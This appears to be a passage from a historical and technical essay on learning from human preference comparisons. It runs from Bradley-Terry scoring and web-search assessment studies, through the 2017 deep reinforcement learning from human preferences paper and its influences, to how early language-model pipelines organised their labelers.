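Bradley and Terry illustrated their method with roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times, which makes 15 choices per judge. Judge 1 chose diet 1 once and the other two diets seven times each.

The best-fitting scores are those that make the recorded choices most probable. In this model, they are also the scores for which each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Judge 1 chose diets 2 and 3 equally often, so they get equal scores. Diet 1 won one of its ten comparisons, so its chance against either of the others must be 10%, or odds of one to nine. Its score is therefore ln 9, or about 2.2 points, below theirs. Diet 2's expected wins are then 5 × 0.9 against diet 1 plus 5 × 0.5 against diet 3, which equals its actual seven.

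The scores in this table are relative to diet 1.

| Diet | Judge 1: wins | Score | Judge 2: wins | Score | Both: wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.20 | 5 | −0.58 | 12 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.20 | 3 | −1.15 | 10 | 0.27 |

Diet 1 ranked last in the combined scores, although judge 2 chose it most often. Bradley attributes the large differences in the data to disagreement between the judges. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons of many labelers can hide disagreement among them in the same way.

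The method also fails if an item never wins. If diet 1 had lost all ten comparisons, lowering its score would always have improved the fit, so no finite score would have been best.

### Grading and comparing web pages

These models turn choices into scores, but they don't show that people choose more reliably than they rate. Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) tested whether people do so with search results in *Here or There*. Six Microsoft employees with experience of such work judged the top pages that three search engines returned for 51 queries, about 12 pages per query.

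For each query, some assessors graded every page on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect", others picked the better page of each pair, and still others did the same but could also say that one page was "definitely" better. At least two people used each method on each query, so the researchers could measure agreement. Assessors comparing pairs could not declare a tie, but they could mark a page as bad, which removed it from later pairs.

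Two assessors gave a page the same grade only about 43% of the time. Assessors have more ways to disagree when choosing among five grades than between two pages, so Carterette and colleagues converted the grades into preferences by favoring the page with the higher grade and breaking ties with a coin flip. The converted preferences agreed on about 64% of pairs, compared with about 75% when assessors compared the pages directly.

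This result depends on how the researchers treated ties. If two assessors would have agreed on more than about 80% of the pairs with equal grades, the converted grades would have shown more agreement than the direct comparisons. That seems unlikely, because assessors would have had to agree more often about pages that looked equally good than they did about pairs in general.

Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 2.9 seconds against 6.3 for a grade. The interface helped by keeping the preferred page on the screen and replacing only the other one. When a comparison included a page the assessor had not seen before, the median was 3.9 seconds, still less than for a grade.

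### The same test with crowdworkers

The six assessors were experienced, and each had compared all the pages for a query, so their consistency partly reflected each person agreeing with their own earlier judgments. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, repeated the test with crowdworkers, who usually judged only a few of the pairs for a query. For each of 12 queries, the researchers collected three judgments of each of 12 documents and of each of the 66 possible pairs.

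They also checked whether preferences were transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The table gives agreement as kappa, which is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement. The expert labels came from TREC, a long-running series of public tests of search systems.

| Measure | Grades | Comparisons, no ties | Comparisons, ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
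| Agreement among workers | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Agreement with experts | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Transitive sets of three | – | 96% | 75% |
| Average time, with reading | 24 seconds | 34 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Total cost | $9.36 | $62.10 | $76.80 |

Comparisons again produced more agreement, at least when workers had to choose. The 0.53 figure rests on the assumption that workers would match the experts half the time on pairs the experts had graded equally.

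The speed advantage disappeared because workers had to read two documents for each comparison, and reading took most of the time. After reading, they took an average of 1.8 seconds to choose and 2.6 seconds to grade, a difference that could be due to chance. RLHF labelers are usually in a similar position, since they have to read two answers before comparing them.

Allowing ties reduced agreement because workers disagreed about how large a difference had to be to count. It also made the preferences less transitive. A worker may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, but still see one between A and C because the two small differences add up. Removing the tie option avoids this problem, but then readers can't tell from the data which choices were close to arbitrary.

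### Choosing between images and animations

*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) describes a tool for artists who know how a material in a computer-generated image should look but not which settings will produce it. The possible combinations are endless, and the settings interact, so an artist who fixes the shine may spoil the colour. The tool shows two images, the artist picks the better one, and the tool proposes another pair.

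Brochu and colleagues asked for comparisons because a person's use of a rating scale can drift over time. The 2017 RLHF system used comparisons for a related reason.

The tool estimates how much the artist would like any combination of settings, assuming that similar settings produce similarly attractive images. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. To decide what to show next, it looks for the settings with the greatest expected improvement on the best image so far:

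expected improvement = (m − b) × Φ(d) + s × φ(d), with d = (m − b) / s

m is the predicted score, s its uncertainty and b the predicted score of the best image so far. Φ(d) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of d, and φ(d) is the height of the curve at d. Suppose b is 1. An image with a predicted score of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.008. One with a predicted score of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.8 has an expected improvement of 0.16, so the tool would show the second image despite its lower predicted score.

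A common active learning strategy selects whatever is most uncertain, including images the artist will almost certainly dislike. In simulations with two settings, the tool's method did better after 20 comparisons than the uncertainty strategy after 50. With six settings, neither reliably found the best combination within 50 comparisons. The simulated artists always chose the better image.

The tool needs to be accurate only about the images an artist might want. A reward model also has to score poor answers correctly, because the language model will produce some during training.

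In *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010) adapted the method to animated smoke, which had 12 settings. Users found comparing pairs inefficient and wanted more options, so the new tool showed four animations at a time. Users who had learned what a setting did could fix its value or limit its range. The tool also used choices from earlier sessions to avoid values that rarely produced good smoke. Brochu's thesis, *Interactive Bayesian optimization* (2010), reports that interfaces of this kind were much more efficient and effective than adjusting the settings by hand.

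In 2016, Advait Sarkar and colleagues tested a method they called setwise comparison. Clinicians sorted small sets of videos of patients with multiple sclerosis, and an algorithm combined the results into a score for each video. This was more efficient than comparing the videos in pairs and produced more consistent labels.

Much of the saving comes from watching or reading each item fewer times. Someone who ranks four videos makes six pairwise comparisons in four viewings, while judging six separate pairs would take 12. Just picking the best and worst of the four determines the order of five of the six pairs. The InstructGPT labelers also saved reading by ranking several answers at a time, and researchers later built interfaces for comparing larger groups of answers.

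### What a comparison leaves out

A single comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is. Repeated comparisons produce a gap between scores, but the gap depends on how consistently people choose one item, not on how much the difference matters. Suppose two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, and 99% of labelers prefer the correct one. The Bradley-Terry gap is ln 99, or about 4.6 points. If another pair differs by a subtle error in the dose of a medicine, and only 73% prefer the correct one, the gap is about one point.

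Asking people how strongly they prefer an item may not solve this. When one assessor in *Here or There* said a page was definitely better, a second assessor said the same only about a fifth of the time.

Comparisons also leave out absolute quality. One answer can win whether both are useless or both are excellent, and Bradley-Terry scores have no zero point that separates good from bad. The "Bad" button in *Here or There* restored some of this information.

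Grades also lose information, particularly about differences among the best items. In *Assessing top-k preferences*, Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020) describe a question about which foods are high in iron. Assessors had given 55 passages the top grade. One of these passages listed nine kinds of food, while another was mainly about the nutrients in broccolini. Each could pass as a good answer alone, but the list was clearly more useful when the two were compared.

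### Reducing the number of pairs

The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of items. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 pages make 105. At the median speeds in *Here or There*, comparing all 105 pairs would take about five minutes, while grading the 15 pages would take just over a minute and a half.

If an assessor prefers A to B and B to C, the system can infer a preference for A over C without asking. Sorting methods that use this need roughly n × log₂ n comparisons for n pages, or about 59 for 15 pages. The experienced assessors' preferences were transitive in this way in over 99% of sets of three, so Carterette and colleagues considered the inference safe. Letting assessors discard bad pages reduced the number of comparisons to about 40, or just under two minutes of work.

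They reduced it further, to about 15, by asking only for the preferences needed to decide which of two search engines was better. If both engines rank one page above another, the assessor's preference between those pages can't affect the result. The assessor can also stop once the remaining pairs can't change which engine wins. This saving doesn't apply when developers need a full ranking.

Even with transitivity, larger sets take many judgments. *A Test Collection of Preference Judgments* (Carterette, Bennett and Chapelle, 2008) stored the order of 50 documents per query in just 50 records, enough to reconstruct all 1,225 preferences. But finding that order by sorting takes around 280 comparisons if assessors discard no documents, and the researchers suspected that tiredness had added errors. A wrong choice also does more damage when a system draws inferences from it, because it can put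 a document on the wrong side of many others.

Clarke and colleagues combined the two kinds of judgment, using grades to narrow the list and then comparisons to order only the best few items, which a searcher is most likely to see.

The Bradley-Terry model can also estimate results for pairs that were never compared, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the items. In one of Bradley's examples, tasters compared four versions of a product but never tried versions 3 and 4 together. From the other five pairs, the model estimates that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time. This estimate depends on the assumption that all four versions lie on a single scale.

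### Recent evidence from human raters

Human scores for language-model output vary about as much as grades for web pages did. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, three people scored the same 300 items. Any two of them gave the same score 46–53% of the time and were within one point of each other 78–82% of the time. The scorers did not compare the items, so these figures don't show whether comparisons would have been more consistent.

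Judges still differ in taste when they compare texts instead of rating them. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), human reviewers and a model judged 30 pairs of texts. The model agreed with the reviewer about which text followed the instructions better on 63% of pairs, but about which was better written on only 40%. Each pair had only one human reviewer, so the study can't show whether two people would have agreed more often.

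*Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) still cites the search experiments, along with similar studies, for the claim that comparisons increase agreement between human assessors. But assessors who share a bias can agree and still be wrong. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that length and tone influence both people and models more when they compare than when they score.

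Scores and comparisons may also give developers different training data. Bansal, Dang and Grover found in 2024 that the preferences implied by ratings were often inconsistent with those from rankings, for both human and AI annotators, as Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues note in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025).

### Recent evidence from model judges

Developers now often use language models to judge other models' answers, and the choice between scores and comparisons matters for these judges too. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five models judged 403 pairs of answers in which one answer used information about the user appropriately and the other did not. The models picked the appropriate one 89% of the time when they compared the two answers, but when they scored each answer separately, the appropriate one got the higher score in 63% of pairs.

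Most of the difference comes from ties, which made up 36% of the scored pairs. The wrong answer got the higher score in about 1% of the scored pairs but won about 11% of the comparisons. If a coin flip settled the ties, scoring would be right about 81% of the time. Separate scores were therefore less informative, but they were seldom wrong when they favoured one answer.

Comparisons can also magnify differences that shouldn't matter. Tripathi and colleagues had four open models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its facts. The models reversed their preference in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each answer separately.

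Some of this stability could be because scores are too coarse to register small changes of any kind, but another of their experiments suggests there is more to it. The models judged one answer that followed all the formatting instructions and another that broke at least one. When the faulty answer was made more assertive, the models picked the right answer much less often in comparisons, while their scores stayed about as accurate. Tripathi and colleagues recommend scores for judging correctness or whether an answer follows instructions. The models they tested date from 2024, so newer ones may be less affected by such changes.

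When answers were equally good, the same models gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar problem in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model gave two sets of answers average scores less than 0.4 points apart out of ten, yet picked winners when comparing them, and often picked a different winner when it judged the same pair again.

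In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a Gemini model judging speech preferred louder recordings to quieter ones when it compared them, but volume had no significant effect on the scores it gave them separately. The comparisons made the bias easier to detect, but a developer who trained a speech model on them could end up rewarding volume.

A judge can also see two answers together and still grade each one. In *MENLO* (2025), which tested how natural models sound in 47 languages, model judges that did this predicted preferences up to 18% more accurately than judges that saw one answer at a time. They also did better than judges that saw one answer along with three graded examples. Separate grades also record each answer's absolute quality and allow ties.

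## How human comparisons entered deep reinforcement learning in 2017

By 2017, researchers had used people's comparisons to rank web pages, adjust computer graphics and train small simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to train much more complex agents. The team, mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, said it had based its approach mainly on two earlier papers. It is less clear whether the method also drew on interactive systems such as Crayons. The developers of InstructGPT later adapted the approach to language models.

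### Comparing clips while the agent trains

Reinforcement learning works well when a program can calculate the reward, as in a video game with a score, but nobody has a formula like that for scrambling an egg. A person could give the rewards instead, but in Christiano and colleagues' experiments each Atari agent practised for 50 million steps, so that person would have had to judge more than 900 hours of play. They therefore had people judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and used those judgements to train a reward model that scored the rest.

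Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes behaviour that the reward model scores highly more likely.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from this behaviour and shows them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

The agent keeps practising while the person decides, so training does not have to be as fast as it was in Crayons.

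Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The system counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

The reward model assigns a reward to every step, and a clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula is the sum of its rewards. The person doesn't say which moment decided the choice, so the model has to infer it from many comparisons. For example, if the person keeps rejecting clips in which the ball gets past the player's paddle, the model learns to give low rewards when that happens.

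### Allowing for careless answers

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, mistakes become extremely rare when one clip is much better than the other. But a person can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. A random answer favours each clip equally often, so

adjusted probability = 0.9 × P + 0.05

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability. A lead of one point gives 73% under the original formula and about 71% under the adjusted one. However large the lead, no prediction exceeds 95%.

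The adjustment matters most when an answer is surprising. Suppose clip A leads by seven points, so that P is 99.9%, and a person picks B by mistake. Without the adjustment, training would push hard to reduce A's lead, because the model gave this answer a probability of only 0.1%. With the adjustment, the push is about 60 times weaker. The disadvantage is that the adjustment also weakens the effect of a surprising answer when the person is right, so a confident error in the model can take longer to correct.

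### Asking where reward models disagree

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their rewards. To choose which pairs of clips people would compare, the system gathered ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most.

Suppose the three models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, while for another pair all three give 50%. The average is the same, but the system would request a human comparison only for the first pair, where the models disagree. The other pair may show two equally good clips, in which case a comparison would do little to improve the models.

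The robot Simon had chosen its questions in a similar way. In the 2017 experiments, this approach did worse on some tasks than choosing questions at random. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate the value of each answer, as later methods for asking clarifying questions do.

A program supplied the answers in these tests, so they could not measure whether the selected pairs were easier for people to judge. Choosing pairs by disagreement may help human labelers if it tends to select clips that look clearly different.

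### What the contractors were asked to do

Contractors provided most of the human feedback. They received written instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen", with an explanation of what counted as better for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and height broke ties. The contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it.

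Two clips could start from very different situations, so contractors were instructed to judge only what they saw. They were not to rate an agent higher for having more lives left. If an agent was already dead when a clip began, they were to treat this as average play.

| Set-up | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
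| Comparisons of an untrained agent's behaviour | About 175 | 500 |
| Length of each clip | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

An average answer took three to five seconds, and the total human time per task ranged from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Contractors against synthetic answers

Christiano and colleagues compared these results with those of a "synthetic oracle", a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. They also trained agents directly on the true reward.

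On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Human answers were usually 50% to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones. They worked better than synthetic answers for Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because contractors were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

The Atari results were more mixed. Most agents improved substantially, but many did not match those trained on the game's score. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic ones, or roughly 3,300. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human comparisons were less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven rate, which could leave too many comparisons from one stage of training. They did not test how much each problem contributed.

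In Q*bert, the agent trained by people never learned to beat the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent learned better from people's feedback than from the score. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes a car, so it seldom earns points, but contractors tended to reward any progress toward overtaking. Sophie's teachers had also used rewards to guide a learner toward the next step.

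Each human result came from a single run, while the other results were averages of three or five runs, so small differences on a single task may be due to chance.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which they had no reward formula. They trained Hopper to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. This was closer to interactive machine learning than the work with contractors, because the researchers giving feedback wanted the backflip for their own demonstration, and each new set of clips showed them what the agent had learned.

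### Why feedback could not stop early

Christiano and colleagues tested whether people had to keep answering throughout training by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning. Agents trained this way often did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

This happened because the agent's behaviour changed during training, so the reward model could learn only part of the true reward from the early clips. For example, an untrained Pong player probably misses the ball often and seldom scores, so the reward model learns more from its clips about losing points than about winning them. A better player reaches situations that the comparisons never covered, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

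The failure occurred because training needs comparisons of the agent's current behavior, even when the answers are all correct. Human error was not the cause, because these tests also used synthetic answers. A shortage of labels was not the cause either, since the Atari agents started with 5,000 comparisons instead of receiving 5,500 over the whole of training.

In the main experiments, the system requested comparisons less and less often as training went on. For Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, which gave more weight to recent behaviour. This resembles the usual remedy for concept drift. Christiano and colleagues justified it by the change in the agent, but it could also help if a labeler's standards changed.

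### Comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. They reported this from experience and gave no figures. Their experiment compared training the reward model on synthetic comparisons with training it on each clip's exact total reward, so it did not measure how consistently people answered.

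Comparisons worked much better than exact scores for the robots, even though the scores contained more information and no human inconsistency. This is probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which makes it harder to train a model to predict totals. A model that predicts comparisons only has to identify the better clip. For Atari, the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, and neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

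The experiment is therefore evidence that comparisons can be easier for a reward model to learn from. It does not show whether people judge more reliably when they compare, which the earlier experiments with search results tested directly.

### How long a clip should be

The choice of clip length balanced how much the model learned from each comparison against how long a person took to make it. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame. If people had compared single frames instead, the robots would have needed many more comparisons to do as well.

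Very short clips did not save much time, because people first had to work out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time needed to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true, so that people would not spend most of their time understanding the situation.

This finding concerns labelers as well as algorithms, although the researchers reported no separate user study. They had less financial reason to reduce labeling time further, because five hours of labeling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, while the computing for an Atari agent cost about $25.

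### The approach of Akrour and colleagues

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as two papers by Riad Akrour's group in France. The earlier paper, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), describes a robot that shows an expert a complete attempt at a task. The expert says whether it is better than the best attempt so far. The robot then updates its estimate of what the expert values and uses that estimate to choose another attempt.

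APRIL selects the new attempt that should leave the expert with the best result after choosing between it and the best attempt so far. Suppose the best attempt so far is worth 5. One new attempt is certain to be worth 6, while another is equally likely to be worth 1 or 10. The expert can keep the old attempt if the new one is worse, so showing the risky one gives an average value of (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5, which is better than the 6 from showing the safe one.

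Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL with a simulated expert on two problems: getting an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient. After about 15 comparisons, it did as well as a method that had started with an expert's demonstration. They noted that an expert might dislike an attempt because of only part of it, and suggested learning preferences about fragments of attempts.

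In the 2017 method, people compared clips instead of complete attempts. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as the earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time.

The later paper, *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), also allowed for human mistakes. In its model, people err only when two attempts are close in value, whereas the 2017 model assumes people sometimes answer at random even when the choice is obvious.

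Their simulations showed that a user's mistakes also depend on which attempts the user is asked to compare. When the system assumed that a simulated user was less reliable than they were, it learned more slowly and showed less useful attempts. These attempts were harder to compare, so the user made more mistakes. A fixed 10% rate of random answers cannot represent this effect, and Christiano and colleagues did not measure whether their contractors' error rate changed during training.

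### Short clips from Wilson and colleagues

Christiano and colleagues said their way of asking people questions closely followed *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. In that paper's method, an expert sees two short runs that begin in the same state and picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. Wilson and colleagues considered short runs easier to assess than complete solutions.

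One of Wilson and colleagues' methods, query by disagreement, draws two possible versions of the desired behaviour from those that fit the expert's earlier answers. If the two would act differently enough, it shows the expert a run of each. Wilson and colleagues wanted the runs to differ partly because people find similar runs hard to compare and make more mistakes.

A slower method, which estimated how much each answer would change the learner's beliefs, did slightly better on three of the four tasks. On the hill-climbing car task, 50 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 500 random ones. On two other tasks, choosing questions carefully brought little improvement. An automated expert supplied all the answers, so the arguments about what people find easy were plausible but untested.

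Christiano and colleagues did not assume they could reset an agent to any situation, so the two clips in a comparison could start from different states. Contractors therefore needed instructions about lives and earlier events. People still gave useful answers in the experiments.

### What the reference list contains

The 2017 paper cites 45 works, mostly on reinforcement learning and related methods. A few come from research on interactive systems:

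- Picbreeder, which Jimmy Secretan and colleagues presented at CHI in 2008, is a website where people pick pictures they like and the program creates variations on them.
- A 2006 paper by Machwe and Parmee adds machine learning to an interactive design tool that evolves its designs.
- Brochu and colleagues' 2010 paper describes their tool for animating smoke.
- A paper by Knox and Stone appeared in 2013 at IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces.

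The first three appear in a single sentence, alongside a project on evolving Super Mario players, as examples of using human preferences outside reinforcement learning. The sentence does not describe what the 2017 method took from them.

The reference list includes nothing by Fails and Olsen, Fogarty, Amershi, Cakmak, Kulesza or Horvitz. It includes Picbreeder but not CueFlik, although both appeared at CHI in the same year, so a citation to one CHI paper is weak evidence that the authors knew others.

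### The case for indirect inheritance

The best-documented link between interactive systems and deep reinforcement learning is Brochu's tool for artists. Akrour and colleagues wrote in 2012 that this tool and a method for online recommendations had inspired their own method, APRIL. In 2014, they said that, as far as they knew, Brochu had been the first to investigate this kind of interactive loop. Christiano and colleagues later said that their work followed Akrour's.

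However, APRIL mainly took from Brochu the idea of choosing each new item for its expected benefit, whereas the 2017 system chose questions by disagreement. Akrour's group had published a version of its loop in 2011, before APRIL, and calling Brochu the first to study the loop does not show that the group learned it from that work. Brochu's influence on query selection is therefore clearer than on the overall loop.

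Another possible route is TAMER, which Knox and Stone described in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). They trained a model to predict a person's rewards, so that the agent could generalise from them and keep acting when the person was away. At each moment, the agent chose the action with the highest predicted reward. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average.

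Knox and Stone's 2013 paper, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, came closer to the 2017 method. It trained a reward model on a person's key presses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm planned ahead using the model's current predictions. Christiano and colleagues used much of the same structure, with comparisons instead of key presses and a complex environment instead of a small grid. They cited the paper and acknowledged that TAMER also learned a reward function, but described its algorithm as less similar to theirs than those of Akrour and Wilson.

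TAMER had links to research on interactive machine learning. Knox and Stone listed "interactive machine learning" as a keyword of their 2013 paper, and that year's IUI conference had a workshop on the subject. Knox then co-wrote *Power to the People* with Amershi and colleagues, which discussed both Crayons and learning from human reward.

But the 2009 and 2013 TAMER papers do not cite Fails and Olsen, who built Crayons, or any of the other interface researchers missing from the 2017 list. Both cite the work on Sophie, and the 2009 paper also draws on animal training and on robot dogs that learned from clicks. *Power to the People* appeared after both papers, so it does not connect them to the interface research.

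Even if TAMER influenced the 2017 method, the later method did not learn from feedback as immediately. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing*, a 2019 paper, describes both TAMER and a method that trains a reward predictor on people's choices, and criticises the second for a substantial lag between feedback and learning.

The case for interactive evolution is weaker. Picbreeder shows that people can guide a search by choosing among results, even if they can't describe what they want. But in Picbreeder the chosen pictures are used directly to produce the next variations, while the 2017 method uses people's choices to train a reward model, which then scores millions of steps that no person sees.

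### The case for common descent

Some of the similarities can be explained without a link between the two fields, because both could draw on older research in statistics and psychology. Christiano and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry, the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, and Arpad Elo's book on chess ratings. Akrour and colleagues had also discussed Luce's and Shepard's work. Brochu and Wilson and colleagues both used a bell curve to represent inconsistent choices, much as Thurstone had in 1927.

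This is the simplest explanation for the formula. A researcher who needs to turn choices into scores can find the formula in a statistics paper without knowing how people judged web pages or animations.

A shared tradition in active learning may also explain why the robot Simon and the 2017 agents asked similar questions. Query by committee dates from the early 1990s. Wilson and colleagues named it as the model for query by disagreement, and Cakmak's group used it for Simon. Christiano and colleagues compared their rule to a 2014 method by Daniel and colleagues for learning rewards.

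In the 2017 paper, people watch short clips and keep answering as the agent improves. Shared statistics do not explain these choices, which concern the work of labeling, and the paper gives other reasons for them.

### The case for independent rediscovery

Designers using Crayons and the 2017 labelers both had to keep responding to the system's latest behaviour, because each round of training could produce new mistakes. This shared problem may have led developers to the same solution in both cases.

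Christiano and colleagues learned several such lessons from their own work. They found comparisons easier to give consistently, used early experiments to set the allowance for random answers, and tested what happened when feedback stopped. They cited no interface research for these choices.

This is good evidence that they did not need the earlier studies to reach these conclusions, but weaker evidence that the ideas were new to them, since researchers often test ideas they have read about. For example, the practice of collecting feedback throughout learning came from Akrour's loop, which was described in a paper they cited. The 2017 experiment showed why this practice mattered for a more complex agent.

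| Part of the 2017 method | Source or reason its authors gave | Similar work they did not cite |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cycle of comparing and learning | Akrour and colleagues | Crayons and CueFlik |
| Short clips | Wilson and colleagues | – |
| Scores from comparisons | Bradley and Terry, Luce, Shepard and Elo | Thurstone |
| Questions on which models disagree | Daniel and colleagues | Simon's questions |
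| Comparisons instead of scores | Their own experience | Experiments with search results |

The authors most likely took the cycle and the clips from earlier research, because they said whose work they followed. The best explanation for the formula, and probably for the choice of questions, is that they and the earlier researchers drew on the same older sources. They most likely arrived at their preference for comparisons over scores independently, although Brochu had given a similar reason for it and they cited one of Brochu's papers.

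### What citations cannot settle

A paper's citations do not prove which earlier works its authors knew about or were influenced by. They may have learned an idea from a colleague or a talk, or left out a paper to save space. Authors also often find related work after they have designed a method, or add it when a reviewer asks.

The people around the 2017 paper had some contact with research on interactive learning. Jan Leike, its second author, had co-written a paper on the cost of observing rewards for Future of Interactive Learning Machines, a 2016 workshop at the machine-learning conference NIPS. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who were thanked for reading drafts of the 2017 paper, had co-written one of the papers it cites, on learning from scores. These connections make it more likely that ideas about human feedback reached the team in conversation, but they do not show that anyone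 discussed Crayons or CueFlik.

The authors' statements about Akrour and Wilson are stronger evidence than the rest of the list, because in them the authors explain what the method took from each. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike and several colleagues, again cites earlier research on learning from preferences. By then the authors had had another year to find related work, so its references are weaker evidence of what shaped the original design.

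## How the first language-model pipelines organised their labelers, 2019 to 2022

The contractors in the 2017 experiments watched clips of robots and video games, and on most tasks the researchers could check the results against a true score. Text has no such score, so when OpenAI and then Anthropic applied the method to language models, they had to rely on people, including their own staff, to read the output and judge whether the labels had taught the model the right thing. Four papers from 2019 to 2022 describe whom they hired, what they asked those people to do and how often the model changed in response.

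### Choosing the best of four texts

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, used labels to train GPT-2, an early language model, on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive one. The other two were summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles.

The labelers were freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. OpenAI sent Scale a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons that its researchers had made. Scale taught the task to a small trusted group and collected examples on which several of them agreed. It then hid these examples in the freelancers' work as tests and removed people who did badly on them.

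A labeler saw a text with four continuations or summaries and picked the best. They could not rank the rest or explain the choice. Offering four options at once saved reading time. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed and they got used to its output.

In the main summarisation runs, people judged the model's latest output while it trained. The researchers fitted the reward model at the start and refitted it 19 times. If f is the share of training completed, N the total number of labels and N₀ the number collected beforehand, the run needed

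labels by point f = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − f)²)

By the halfway point of training, labelers had to have supplied 75% of the labels that were not collected at the start, and training paused if they fell behind. For the style tasks, this live feedback made no clear difference compared with collecting every label at the start. For summaries, on about 65% of texts, labelers preferred the model trained with live feedback.

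### Summaries that copied the text

After training on 60,000 labels, the summarisation models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for the copying. Labelers were instructed to penalise false statements but were told nothing about copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each of two datasets and found 26 accurate in one and 29 in the other. A model first trained on human-written summaries copied less, but only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate.

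The other explanation is that some labelers took a shortcut, because checking whether a summary is copied is quicker than checking whether it is good. The researchers thought accuracy alone could not explain why people so strongly preferred copied text to human-written summaries. They did not catch the behaviour during training, partly because collecting labels live made them hard to check in time.

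This pipeline updated its model more often during training than the three that followed, but this did not prevent the problem. Scale labelers, who did not need the summaries, gave the corrections instead of the researchers who cared about them.

### Batches and closer contact

In OpenAI's next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues attributed the earlier trouble to a mismatch between what the researchers wanted and what the labelers had judged. They stopped collecting labels during training, sent out large batches instead, and worked much more closely with the labelers.

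Engineering problems were another reason to use batches. In the live system, a bug in labeling, reward modelling or reinforcement learning stopped the whole process. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

The researchers hired labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling companies, and paid them by the hour. New recruits did paid practice comparisons. For some of these, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

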